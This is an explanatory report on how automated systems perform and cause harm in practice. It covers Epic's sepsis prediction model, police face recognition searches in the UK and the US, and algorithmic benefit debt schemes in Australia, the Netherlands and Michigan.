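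| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The thresholds matter most to a hospital about to switch the model on. Epic recommends starting an evaluation with a threshold of 25 (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*). In Michigan, that threshold would catch fewer than 60% of cases, because catching 60% there takes a threshold as low as 14. At the other three sites, it would catch more than 60% and produce more false alarms than the table implies.

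Version 1 kept running in the background at all four sites, which allowed a direct comparison on the same patients. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and 7% to 14% of its alerts were correct. Version 2 did better at every site. Yet version 1 at its best site (0.84) ranked patients slightly better than version 2 did in Michigan (0.82), so the hospital could affect performance as much as the software version. The comparison slightly favours version 2, because Epic developed it to predict the same definition of sepsis that Wong and colleagues used in their evaluation, while version 1 was trained on billing codes.

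Local tuning makes the sites harder to compare, because four hospitals that retrain version 2 on their own records have four different models of the same design. Differences between their results may come from the models as well as the settings. Wong and colleagues could not say how the untuned version would have performed. Tuttle's team tested the untuned version on 31,951 visits and stays at three hospitals in and around Boston and found an AUROC of 0.86, well within the range of the tuned versions. This suggests that tuning may not account for most of the improvement over version 1, although results from one group of hospitals are not enough to be sure.

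Version 2 is unreliable in the first hour of a visit until the laboratory has returned a blood count, so the 60% in the table excludes people who developed sepsis before then. These patients made up 30.1% of sepsis cases in Michigan and 9.8% at Emory. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of all cases in Michigan and 54% at Emory. The number of patients the software can help therefore depends partly on how quickly a hospital can draw and process blood.

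### Why the hospital with the least sepsis did not have the worst alerts

The share of correct alerts should be lowest where sepsis is rarest. Suppose two hospitals each see 10,000 patients and use a model with Oregon's sensitivity of 60% and specificity of 88%. One hospital has MetroHealth's base rate of sepsis and the other has Oregon's.

| | Sepsis in 1.8% of patients | Sepsis in 6.4% of patients |
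|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 180 | 640 |
| Correct alerts | 108 | 384 |
| False alarms | 1,178 | 1,123 |
| Positive predictive value | 108 of 1,286 (8.4%) | 384 of 1,507 (25.5%) |

The second column closely matches Oregon's actual result. The first greatly underestimates performance at MetroHealth, where 20% of alerts were correct. That share was higher than Michigan's, although sepsis was more than twice as common in Michigan.

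The calculation is wrong because it assumes specificity stays at 88%. The model raised a false alarm for about 4% of the MetroHealth patients who did not have sepsis and about 17% of those in Michigan. For every 10,000 patients, there were roughly 108 correct alerts and 390 false ones at MetroHealth, compared with 246 correct and 1,630 false in Michigan. MetroHealth had less than half as many correct alerts as Michigan, but less than a quarter as many false ones.

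Its patients probably explain much of this. Half of them left within about five hours, and the typical patient received 11 scores, compared with 93 in Michigan. Every new score is another chance for someone without sepsis to cross the threshold. Patients at a specialist hospital are also more likely to have abnormal vital signs for reasons other than sepsis. Wong and colleagues add that the model seems better at detecting infections that patients already have when they arrive than those they develop in hospital. At MetroHealth, 60% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% in Michigan.

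Sicker patients can raise the share of a hospital's alerts that are correct, because more patients have sepsis, but they can also lower it, because more patients look septic without having it. Which effect is stronger varies. Oregon's patients were at least as ill as Michigan's by several measures, yet 26% of Oregon's alerts were correct. With only four sites, all using differently tuned models, it isn't possible to say exactly why.

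Comparisons between parts of one health system avoid the tuning problem. Dutta and colleagues tested a single tuned version of the model at nine hospitals in Massachusetts, without showing the scores to staff. For sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. The model was the same in each setting, and only the patients and their care differed. Emergency departments see people with sprained ankles as well as people in shock, and telling these apart is fairly easy. It is harder to pick out the patients who will develop sepsis in intensive care, where nearly everyone is seriously ill.

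The overall AUROC can therefore overstate how well a model performs. In the same data, it was 0.89 for all patients, 68% of whom went home from the emergency department without being admitted to that hospital. It was 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department. The 0.89 figure would be of little use to a hospital that mainly wants help with its inpatients.

### What counts as sepsis, and what counts as an alert

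No blood test can show for certain whether a patient has sepsis, so researchers apply a definition to the medical records. Dutta and colleagues compared the three definitions that American researchers and health agencies use most, on the same 198,494 visits and stays. Researchers usually use Sepsis-3, which the team had trained its model to predict. The federal government uses SEP-1 for its reports on hospital quality, and public health officials use the Adult Sepsis Event to track how common sepsis is. The last column gives the share of alerts that were correct at a threshold that balances sensitivity against specificity.

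| Definition | Patients with sepsis | AUROC | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 | 5.9% |

For the same model and patients, AUROC is highest under SEP-1, but the share of correct alerts is highest under Sepsis-3. Fewer than half as many people count as having sepsis under SEP-1, so more of the alerts are false even though the model ranks patients better. This is the base-rate effect again, but here the base rate depends on which definition the researchers choose.

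The 0.63 from Michigan in 2021 and the 0.82 from Michigan in 2026 are not directly comparable because the earlier study defined sepsis using a mixture of public health criteria and diagnostic codes, while the later one used Sepsis-3. The test of both versions on the same patients is much better evidence that the software improved.

Sepsis-3 also has a drawback, because it counts patients as septic only if a doctor ordered both antibiotics and a culture, a laboratory test for microbes. A patient whom everyone overlooked therefore does not appear as a missed case. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both for a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain, the alert may be recorded as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results. They consider a large effect unlikely, because the rate of sepsis did not change after version 2 arrived and staff had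 already been receiving alerts from version 1.

The way researchers count alerts also affects the results. Most studies count patients, based on whether the model ever flagged them before sepsis began. But nurses and doctors deal with alerts one at a time, and a patient's first alert may come hours or days too early to be useful. Tuttle and colleagues calculated accuracy both ways for the untuned version 2, with the threshold at 25. When they counted patients, 14.5% of alerts were correct, or about six false alarms for each correct one. When they checked every hour whether a recent high score was followed by sepsis within eight hours, only 4% of alerts were correct, or 24 false alarms for each correct one, and the AUROC was 0.62 instead of 0.86.

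They argue that the 0.86 is too high because it uses hindsight. For patients with sepsis, they had taken the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began and ignored any earlier false alarms. For everyone else, they had taken the highest score of the whole stay, which was usually short. The hourly method has weak points too, since its results depend on using a window of eight hours rather than, say, 24. In the four-system study, a 12-hour window gave 21 to 35 alerts for each case found, while a window covering the whole stay gave four to eight.

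Hospitals can mute repeat alerts to limit false alarms, but when Tuttle's team simulated an eight-hour mute after each alert, the AUROC dropped to 0.53. This is probably because patients who later develop sepsis often trigger a false alarm early on, and the mute then silences the alert that would have come at the right time. A hospital could therefore lose most of the model's value through a setting meant to help staff, even if the software stays the same.

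### From accuracy to harm

None of these figures measures harm. A false alarm takes a few minutes of a nurse's time, or leads to unnecessary tests and antibiotics for the patient if a doctor acts on it. A missed case does harm only if an alert would have led someone to start treatment sooner, and often it would not have. In Houston, half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun.

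The 2021 Michigan study allows a rough estimate of how often version 1 could have helped. Of 6,971 patients with alerts, 843 had sepsis, and 660 of those received timely antibiotics anyway. The alert might have made a difference for the other 183, or one in every 38 patients it flagged. Version 2 has more potential to help. Wong and colleagues compared its alerts with the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics, and the AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. Correct alerts typically came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before that sign. Dutta and colleagues found a weaker result for another sign, the first order for a lactic acid test, which doctors often use when they suspect sepsis. The AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only the scores from before that order.

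Staff who see many false alarms may stop responding to alerts altogether, a problem known as alert fatigue. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) mentions a large health system whose staff acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. If the ignored alerts included correct ones, the health system was running the model without getting much of the benefit. But a low response rate is hard to interpret, because a doctor who is already treating a patient for sepsis has no reason to acknowledge the alert.

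Epic's director of nursing told Healthcare IT News that the model flagged 27% fewer patients than SIRS, a simple checklist based on signs such as temperature and heart rate (*Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*). Fewer alerts are an advantage only if the model still finds the same sepsis cases. TechTarget's *Epic Sepsis Prediction Model Lacks Clinical Decision Support Timeliness* describes a study in which Epic's model was more accurate than the simpler tools at high thresholds, but missed more cases and raised its alerts later.

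The best evidence that the alerts can help patients comes from a randomised trial of 598 patients in MetroHealth's emergency department. Doctors and pharmacists saw the alerts for one group, while the hospital silenced them for the other. Patients in the alert group received antibiotics sooner and spent fewer days in hospital, according to ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*. Yasir Tarabichi, one of the researchers, told Case Western Reserve University that earlier studies had judged the score in isolation, which is not how hospitals use it. This criticism of the accuracy studies is fair, because even a model that ranks patients poorly can be useful if the right people receive its alerts and check them quickly.

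Still, the trial took place in only one emergency department, at MetroHealth, which later turned out to be the site where version 2 ranked patients best. The trial also tested the alert together with the pharmacists' involvement, so a hospital that installed only the alert might benefit less.

Other studies, which are easier to misread, compare patients before and after a hospital introduced the model. Dutta and colleagues discuss one in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44%. They point out that staff who are looking harder for sepsis will also record more mild cases. Suppose a hospital records 100 cases and 20 deaths in one year. The next year it records the same numbers again, plus another 100 mild cases, with two deaths among them. The death rate drops from 20% to 11% even though the alert has saved nobody.

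Counting deaths among all inpatients avoids that problem. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) does this for one health system. It compares 86,884 stays before doctors could see the model's scores with 14,254 stays in the four months afterwards. The study reported deaths in 1.21% of stays, compared with the 1.82% that a statistical model predicted without the alerts. Antibiotic use was also lower than predicted, at 43.5% instead of 47.0%.

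Deaths were a third lower than predicted, but it is hard to credit the alerts with the whole difference. About a third of patients who die in American hospitals have sepsis, so the alerts would have had to prevent almost all of those deaths. It seems more likely that something else also changed, such as the mix of patients, or that the prediction was too high.

Even in very large studies, an effect on deaths is hard to detect because so few patients have sepsis. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) covers nearly 600,000 visits to two children's emergency departments, but only 1,855 involved sepsis. After the hospitals introduced an alert that prompted staff to hold a quick team meeting, children received fluids about 17 minutes sooner. The 30-day death rate among sepsis cases fell from 6.1% (45 of 741) to 4.7% (52 of 1,114),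 but this difference could easily be due to chance.

No one yet knows, therefore, whether version 2 of Epic's model saves lives or how much harm either version has done. The large accuracy studies counted missed cases and false alarms, but not the patients who waited longer for treatment because a low score reassured a doctor, or who suffered side effects from antibiotics they did not need. Finding these patients would require reading individual records and asking staff how they responded to each alert. Later monitoring is also difficult because prompt treatment can prevent the illness the model predicted and make a correct alert look false.

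## Face recognition in police searches

Police use face recognition to identify someone from a picture, so a wrong result can draw in a person with no connection to the case, whereas a sepsis alert concerns a patient hospital staff already know. British police ran 291,341 of these searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, reports these figures from the police inspectorate.

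### How a search works

The probe image is the picture of the unknown person, often a still from a shop or doorbell camera. The software searches for the same face in a collection of photographs called the gallery. On the UK's Police National Database, the gallery is about 19 million custody images, which police take of people they detain.

The software extracts features from the face in the probe image, compares them with those of every face in the gallery and gives each pair a similarity score. It then returns a candidate list of the highest-scoring photographs above the threshold. Under the procedure in the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), a trained operator compares the candidates with the probe image by eye. The operator passes any apparent match to an investigating officer, who must look again and find other evidence before acting.

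Some face in the gallery always scores highest, even if the person police want is not there. Without a threshold, every search for such a person would return a list of wrong people. Testers therefore measure two rates. The true positive identification rate is the share of searches for people in the gallery that return the right person. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that return anyone. This second rate counts searches, so a list of 20 wrong faces counts the same as a list of one.

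A false match puts the people in the gallery at risk but does not harm the unknown person in the probe image, who may well be guilty.

### The test of the UK algorithm

The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, to test the database's algorithm, from the company Cognitec. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets, including custody-style portraits, phone pictures and selfies. The gallery it searched contained about 180,000 real custody images, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men. It ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose portrait was in the gallery and 3,914 for volunteers whose portrait was not.

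With no threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. This shows that it ranks faces very well when the photographs are good, but it doesn't show what happens when the right person is not in the database. The next table gives the results for both kinds of search at five thresholds.

| Threshold | Right person missed, per 1,000 searches for people in the gallery | Wrong person returned, per 1,000 searches for people not in it |
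|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2 | 326 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 131 |
| 0.80 | 10 | 27 |
| 0.85 | 26 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 81 | 0 |

The averages hide large differences between groups. At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive identification rate was 0.04% for white volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 5.5% for Black volunteers. Nearly all the false positives for Black volunteers came from searches for women.

| Group | Wrong person returned, per 1,000 searches at 0.8 | The same at 0.85 | The same at 0.9 | Right person missed, per 1,000 searches at 0.9 |
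|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 87 |
| Asian | 40 | 2 | 0 | 21 |
| Black | 55 | 6 | 0 | 131 |
| Black women | 99 | 12 | 0 | 99 |
| Black men | 4 | 0 | 0 | 170 |

At the highest threshold, the false matches disappear, but the software misses 17% of Black men who are in the gallery, compared with 2% of Asian people. Those misses mainly harm victims of crime, whose cases police may not solve.

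The sizes of these gaps are less certain than their existence. White volunteers were 168 of the 401, which corresponds to roughly 1,600 of the searches. Their rate of 0.04% therefore probably reflects a single false result. A second false result would have doubled that rate and halved the ratio between the groups. Still, a difference this large between white and other volunteers would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 tests.

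Real searches differ from the test in at least three ways. One is that the real gallery is about 100 times as large, and every extra photograph is another chance of a false match. If those chances were independent, the test's overall rate of 2.7% at a threshold of 0.8 would rise to about 94%. That is surely too high, since only 74% of real searches return anyone, but the true rate could easily be many times the rate in the test.

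Photographs in real searches are also of lower quality. The laboratory notes that image quality can shift the scores of both right and wrong matches, so a threshold that works for studio portraits may not suit a blurred camera still. The gallery images can also be poor. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports that a "sizeable portion" of the custody images Scottish police took between 2019 and 2024 were unusable for face recognition.

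The third difference is whom the police search for. The laboratory recalculated its results at a threshold of 0.7 as if the probe images had the same demographic mix as the people police arrest, who are mostly white men. The share of searches that returned a wrong person fell from 34% to 13%, with no change to the software. But Asian men, who made up 7% of the arrests, accounted for 27% of the wrong people at the top of the list. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people in the probe images can affect fairness more than the algorithm's bias.

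### Who chose the threshold

The public learned of these results on 4 December 2025. Police chiefs had heard in September 2024 that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under, according to National Police Chiefs' Council documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained for *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the order the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%.

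Police would have to check how many of the lost results were correct to know how many useful leads that drop removed. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 removed every false result and only 8% of the correct ones. If real searches behaved in the same way, most of the lost results were wrong people. But real probe images may be so poor that correct matches score low as well. In that case, police did lose many suspects at the higher threshold, and the laboratory's accuracy figures describe real searches poorly.

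There were also more options than the dispute suggests. Per 1,000 searches of the test photographs, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.85 would miss 16 more people, but 25 fewer searches would return a wrong person. Raising it again to 0.9 would miss another 55 people, and only two fewer searches would return a wrong person. As with the coronavirus test, the better threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does, so choosing it is partly a policy decision. Detectives looking for a rapist might reasonably accept a longer list of wrong faces than those looking for a shoplifter. Here a low threshold benefited the police and victims of crime, while the risk fell on people in the gallery, especially Black women.

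The police made the choice without involving the data protection regulator. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. It called this "disappointing". Muncaster (2026) reports in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* that in August 2026 the regulator was still pressing forces to follow its recommendations.

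Neither the Home Office nor the police chiefs would tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. According to the Home Office's summary, the algorithm at its operational setting finds the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the gallery. In the test, the rate was 97.4% at a threshold of 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.8. The police therefore probably use a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, where the differences between groups are large.

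### The Home Office's reply and the replacement

The Home Office accepts that the algorithm is more likely to return people from some groups wrongly, but only "in a limited set of circumstances". Its main defence is that a search result is intelligence, not evidence, and that two people check every match before anyone acts on it. It said police had reissued training and guidance, and it asked the police inspectorate to investigate. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, which represents the elected officials who oversee forces, also knew of no one who had suffered, but said this was "more by luck than design", according to the technology news site DIGIT.

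According to CaraComp, the inspectorate's findings, published in November 2026, show that some officers relied too heavily on possible matches without checking them enough. This weakens the defence that officers' checks catch false matches, but CaraComp does not say how often officers skipped the checks, so the checks may still work in most cases. Police also did not always record their searches, and forces had kept custody images they should have deleted, which needlessly exposed the people in them to false matches.

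The Home Office has also bought a new algorithm from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) tested it on the same photographs. Within a certain range of thresholds, the algorithm found the right person every time and never returned a wrong one, so there was no gap between groups. Gaps reappeared outside that range. At a stricter setting, where the algorithm missed 5% of people overall, it missed 7.5% of Black people and 2.6% of Asian people. At a looser setting, where 5% of searches returned false results, the only significant difference was by age.

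A perfect score with about 400 volunteers and good photographs is a large improvement on the Cognitec algorithm's results, but it does not guarantee a perfect score in hundreds of thousands of real searches. A third product, the NEC software that the London and South Wales forces use for some of their searches, also did well. *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* reports no variation between groups in retrospective searches with it. All three tests used the same set of volunteers' photographs, which is strong evidence that the software accounts for much of the gap. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* says that the tested version dates from 2020 and that Cognitec has since improved it several times, so the police could apparently have had a fairer system sooner by updating the one they had.

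The replacement algorithm is late. In December 2025 the Home Office planned to try it out in early 2026, and Wilding and Boffey reported that it would be in operation that year. On 4 November 2026, the Home Office said in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) that forces could roll out a new, independently tested algorithm "from next year". The old one has therefore probably been in use for more than two years since police chiefs learned of its bias. The government also plans a law requiring independent bias tests, and a watchdog that could seek a court injunction to stop a force using the technology.

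### Wrongful arrests in the United States

False matches have put people in jail in the United States. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents several of them, knew of 15 by June 2026 (*Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition*, 2026). Yu and Wessler, who work for the ACLU, name the first 14 and date their arrests between February 2019 and August 2025. Most of the people are Black. The fifteenth appears to be a man from North Carolina who spent three months in jail and lost his job, his home and custody of his children.

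Cases can take years to become public. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, in June 2021 for bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited, and she spent six months in jail. Hers seems to be the Maryland case that reached the AI Incident Database about five years late. A bank investigator had sent a picture of the fraudster to an email list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran a face search and replied with her name. The investigator told one county's police that the name came from face recognition, but told two others only that the suspect had been "recognized", so detectives there could not know how weak the identification was.

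Robert Dillon, a crabber who was then about 50, lived in Fort Myers, Florida. Police in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles away, were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's. The account below comes mainly from Dillon's lawyers, who had just filed the lawsuit in June 2026, so no court had tested it.

The case against Dillon began when an employee of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran grainy surveillance pictures through a face recognition system that the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office operates for police across the state. The system matched them to Dillon with a similarity score of 93%, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. Like Epic's sepsis score, this number is not a probability. In a gallery of millions, several people may score that highly.

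Police then showed a restaurant employee a line-up of photographs, and the employee picked Dillon's. This added very little to the software's match, because the software had chosen Dillon for his resemblance to the man in the pictures, and nobody had chosen the other people in the line-up for theirs. A witness who remembers the culprit only roughly would tend to pick the closest face, whether or not the culprit was there. An identification is strong evidence only if a witness would be unlikely to make it when the suspect is innocent. Yu and Wessler say that line-ups of this kind contributed to at least seven of the wrongful arrests.

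Other evidence suggested that Dillon was not the suspect. An employee had called the suspect a "regular" at the restaurant, but Dillon lived five hours away and had told police that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach. A search of number-plate cameras found no trace of his car near the restaurant in the days around the crime. According to the lawsuit, police left all of this out when they applied for a warrant, so the judge saw the match and the witness's account without the evidence that either might be wrong.

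Police arrested Dillon in August 2024. He spent a night in jail, borrowed money and pledged his truck to pay for bail, and lost income during months of prosecution. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he gave them text messages showing he had been at work on the day of the crime. His police photograph is still online.

In the simple model of harm, the false match was the error, and the line-up and the omissions made it far more likely that someone would act on it. The harm was severe because the authorities had the power to jail and prosecute Dillon. Police could have stopped the sequence at any point before the arrest, most easily by asking where he had been that day, and the match would then have led only to a phone call.

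### Software or procedure

Police and the face recognition industry say that cases like this are failures of procedure. Biometric Update writes that "the tools will fail if the police do". Under good practice, police do not arrest someone based on a match alone, and in Dillon's case they followed that rule only in form. The publication adds that Dillon is white, and that the top-ranked algorithms show very small differences between groups in the latest tests by NIST, the US standards agency.

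Some evidence suggests that leading algorithms still have large gaps between demographic groups. CaraComp cites research in which the best system of March 2025 gave false matches for women over 65 from West Africa 358 times as often as for men aged 35 to 50 from Eastern Europe. This could be true even if the gaps are generally small, because the research compares two narrow groups, probably near opposite ends of the range, and a large ratio can separate two small numbers. If the lower rate were one in a million comparisons, the higher one would be about one in 2,800. The higher rate would matter a great deal in a search through millions of photographs.

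The procedural explanation fits Dillon's case well. Idemia supplies the algorithms for the Florida system, and the Idemia algorithm that the British laboratory tested made no errors at the right threshold. The versions and settings may differ, but the contrast suggests that a good algorithm does not protect people if police give it grainy pictures and skip the checks.

The explanation is weaker as a defence of the technology, though. Yu and Wessler note that police departments already had policies and warnings against treating a match as grounds for arrest, but officers still made the same mistakes. Face recognition also makes good procedure harder to follow, because the people it wrongly matches look like the suspect, and those are the people an officer or a witness is most likely to confuse with the suspect. Police in Detroit arrested Michael Oliver and Porcha Woodruff, even though Oliver's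 tattooed arms and the fact that Woodruff was eight months pregnant should have ruled them out.

Some places have therefore changed the rules instead of relying on officers' judgement. Under a legal settlement, Detroit police may no longer request a warrant based only on a face recognition lead and a photo line-up, and Indiana has passed a similar law. Such a rule would have blocked the warrant for Dillon unless police had found other evidence against him. More than 20 American cities and other jurisdictions have banned police from using the technology.

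### Why 15 arrests do not give a rate

The 15 known wrongful arrests in more than six years can't be converted into a harm rate, because nobody has published the total number of police face recognition searches in the United States. If American police had run 50,000 searches, there would have been one known wrongful arrest for every 3,300 searches, compared with one for every 670,000 if they had run 10 million. The true number of searches is probably large, since the Florida system alone served 263 police departments in mid-2022.

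The count of arrests is also a minimum. People can appear on the list only if they find out that police used face recognition, and in Williams's case the police did not tell the court. Someone who pleads guilty to avoid a long wait in jail may never learn of the search. A rate based on known cases would therefore be too low by an unknown amount, even if the exact number of searches were known.

For the same reason, comparing the 15 American arrests with the absence of reported ones from the UK database does not show that British procedure works better. It may, since British police are supposed to have two people check each match. But British forces do not always record their searches, and Wilding and Boffey found no count of how many people police had questioned after a wrong match.

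Police could keep better figures on face recognition errors. London's Metropolitan Police counts the faces scanned, the alerts and the arrests from its live cameras, which compare passers-by with a watchlist. In 2024–25, 2,067 of its 2,077 alerts (99.5%) were correct, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office. These counts show how rare false alerts are, but even rare errors can cause harm. Live cameras wrongly identified Shaun Thompson, who campaigns against knife crime, and he says officers held him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was. To keep an equivalent record for retrospective searches, police would have to track each candidate from the list to any questioning, arrest or release, including the people whom officers ruled out without contacting them.

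## Automated benefit decisions in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan

While police who receive a wrong match still have to find and arrest the person, a benefit agency can declare a debt by letter and deduct it from the next payment. During the 2010s, agencies in Australia, the Netherlands and the US state of Michigan did this to people who often owed little or nothing. The Australian software did simple division, the Dutch software produced risk scores and Michigan's compared records, so the type of algorithm is unlikely to explain why the harm was so similar.

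### Robodebt: a year's income spread over fortnights

Australia calculates many benefits by the fortnight, so a person who earns nothing for two weeks can claim the full amount for that fortnight. Tax records usually give only a person's total income for the year. A government scheme popularly known as Robodebt compared these yearly totals with fortnightly benefits to find overpayments.

If someone's reported income did not match the tax figure, the agency wrote to ask for an explanation, sometimes about jobs from several years before. Many people had lost their payslips or never saw the letter. The software then spread their income evenly over the period in the tax data, often the whole year, and calculated the benefit they would have been due on that income.

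Suppose a benefit pays 600 dollars a fortnight, and a person loses 50 cents of it for each dollar earned above 200. These rules are invented but resemble the real ones. Two people each earn 26,000 dollars in a year.

| | Works all year | Works for half the year |
|---|---|---|
| Real income | 1,000 in each of 26 fortnights | 2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then nothing |
| Averaged income per fortnight | 1,000 | 1,000 |
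| Fortnights on benefit | 26 | 13, all without work |
| Correct benefit per fortnight | 200 | 600 |
| Benefit per fortnight after averaging | 200 | 200 |
| Apparent debt | 0 | 13 × 400 = 5,200 |

The second person reported everything correctly and still appears to owe 5,200 dollars. Averaging works for people with steady wages, who are probably the majority of taxpayers. But people tend to claim benefits because they have lost a job or can get only occasional shifts, so the agency used the method on the people it suited least.

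Robodebt ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. That is roughly A$4,000 each. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in July 2023. It found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the Social Security Act's rules for calculating income, according to a summary by APRA (2024), the country's financial regulator. The scheme would therefore have been unlawful even if its arithmetic had been perfect.

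Amy Schneider of Economic Justice Australia, a legal advocacy group, writes in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that the Robodebt scheme was known from the start to be inconsistent with social security law. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) examined four checks that might have stopped it but "did not or could not": government lawyers, the appeals tribunal, the ombudsman and the information commissioner.

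The tribunal's failure is the most instructive because some people did appeal and win, but each win cancelled one debt and left the method in use. The commission recommended a public website for first-instance decisions that raise important points of law, and a system to alert senior officials to them. Without these, a person who received a debt notice could not easily find out that the tribunal had already rejected a similar one.

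In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt based on averaged income was invalid. The next year it settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt that relied on averaging. The prime minister, Scott Morrison, apologised in June 2020.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair: a risk score and a harsh recovery rule

The Dutch tax authority's benefits office pays parents part of the cost of childcare in advance and settles the account later. About 583,000 households received the benefit, according to the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The office could not check them all closely, so from April 2013 to November 2019 it ran a risk classification model every month. The model gave each application a score, and staff reviewed those that seemed most likely to contain errors. The office then paid the original amount or a different one, depending on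 what the reviewer concluded.

The model's stated purpose was to choose applications for manual review, and it did not decide that anyone owed money. But officials also passed its risk scores to several fraud investigations. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The data protection authority ruled that using nationality in this way was discriminatory, as the government acknowledged in an answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. In November 2021 the authority fined the finance minister a total of €2.75 million (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021)).

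Selection alone would have caused most parents some inconvenience and worry. The severe damage came from how the office responded to faults. Until late 2019, it generally applied the law as all or nothing. A parent who had received €10,000 in a year and could not document the last €100 of their own contribution might have to repay the full €10,000. The country's highest administrative court upheld this reading for years before abandoning it in October 2019. Parents whom officials labelled as having acted with intent or gross negligence also could not get an ordinary payment plan.

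A court case in The Hague shows how the debts grew. According to Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*, the office reclaimed large sums from one mother in 2007 and from 2011 to 2017. It recovered part of the money by withholding her other benefits, including those for rent and health insurance. The court described a snowball effect that left the family in serious financial need. A family that loses its rent benefit because of a childcare debt is likely to fall behind on rent too.

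In 2017 Sandra Palmen, then a legal adviser at the benefits office, warned in an internal memo that the office had acted unlawfully and should compensate a group of parents. Managers did not follow her advice. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the affair had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it criticised lawmakers and administrative judges as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the following month. Palmen is now the state secretary responsible for compensating the parents.

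### MiDAS: fraud findings without an official

Michigan's unemployment agency went furthest in automating decisions. Its Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) determined whether people qualified for benefits and whether they had committed fraud, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). Bridge Michigan, a local news site, reports that the agency designed MiDAS to operate without human oversight.

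MiDAS used fixed rules. It compared what claimants had reported with their employers' records, and if the two differed, it sent the claimant multiple-choice questions. These often went to an online account the person had stopped checking because their benefits had ended. If the person did not answer in time, or chose an answer the rules treated as suspicious, the system could issue a finding of fraud. Plaintiffs also alleged that it spread wages evenly over the weeks of a quarter, which would be the Robodebt mistake on a smaller scale.

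A difference between two records is weak evidence of fraud, which requires an intention to deceive. The employer may have made a mistake, or the two sides may have described the end of a job differently. MiDAS could not distinguish an honest misunderstanding from a lie, so its designers had in effect chosen to treat many misunderstandings as fraud.

A review that became public in December 2016 found that 93% of the fraud findings made by the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's computer system were wrong, according to the Associated Press (2017). The agency then reviewed about 28,000 other fraud cases from 2013 to 2015. According to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), it had reversed 47.5% of those it had reviewed that year. Staff appear to have had some part in these cases. If so, findings with human involvement were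 wrong about half as often as those made by the computer alone, though staff may have received different kinds of cases. Either way, their involvement was a weak safeguard, since nearly half of the findings were still wrong.

Some of these people may still have been overpaid by mistake, because overturning a fraud finding does not necessarily cancel an overpayment.

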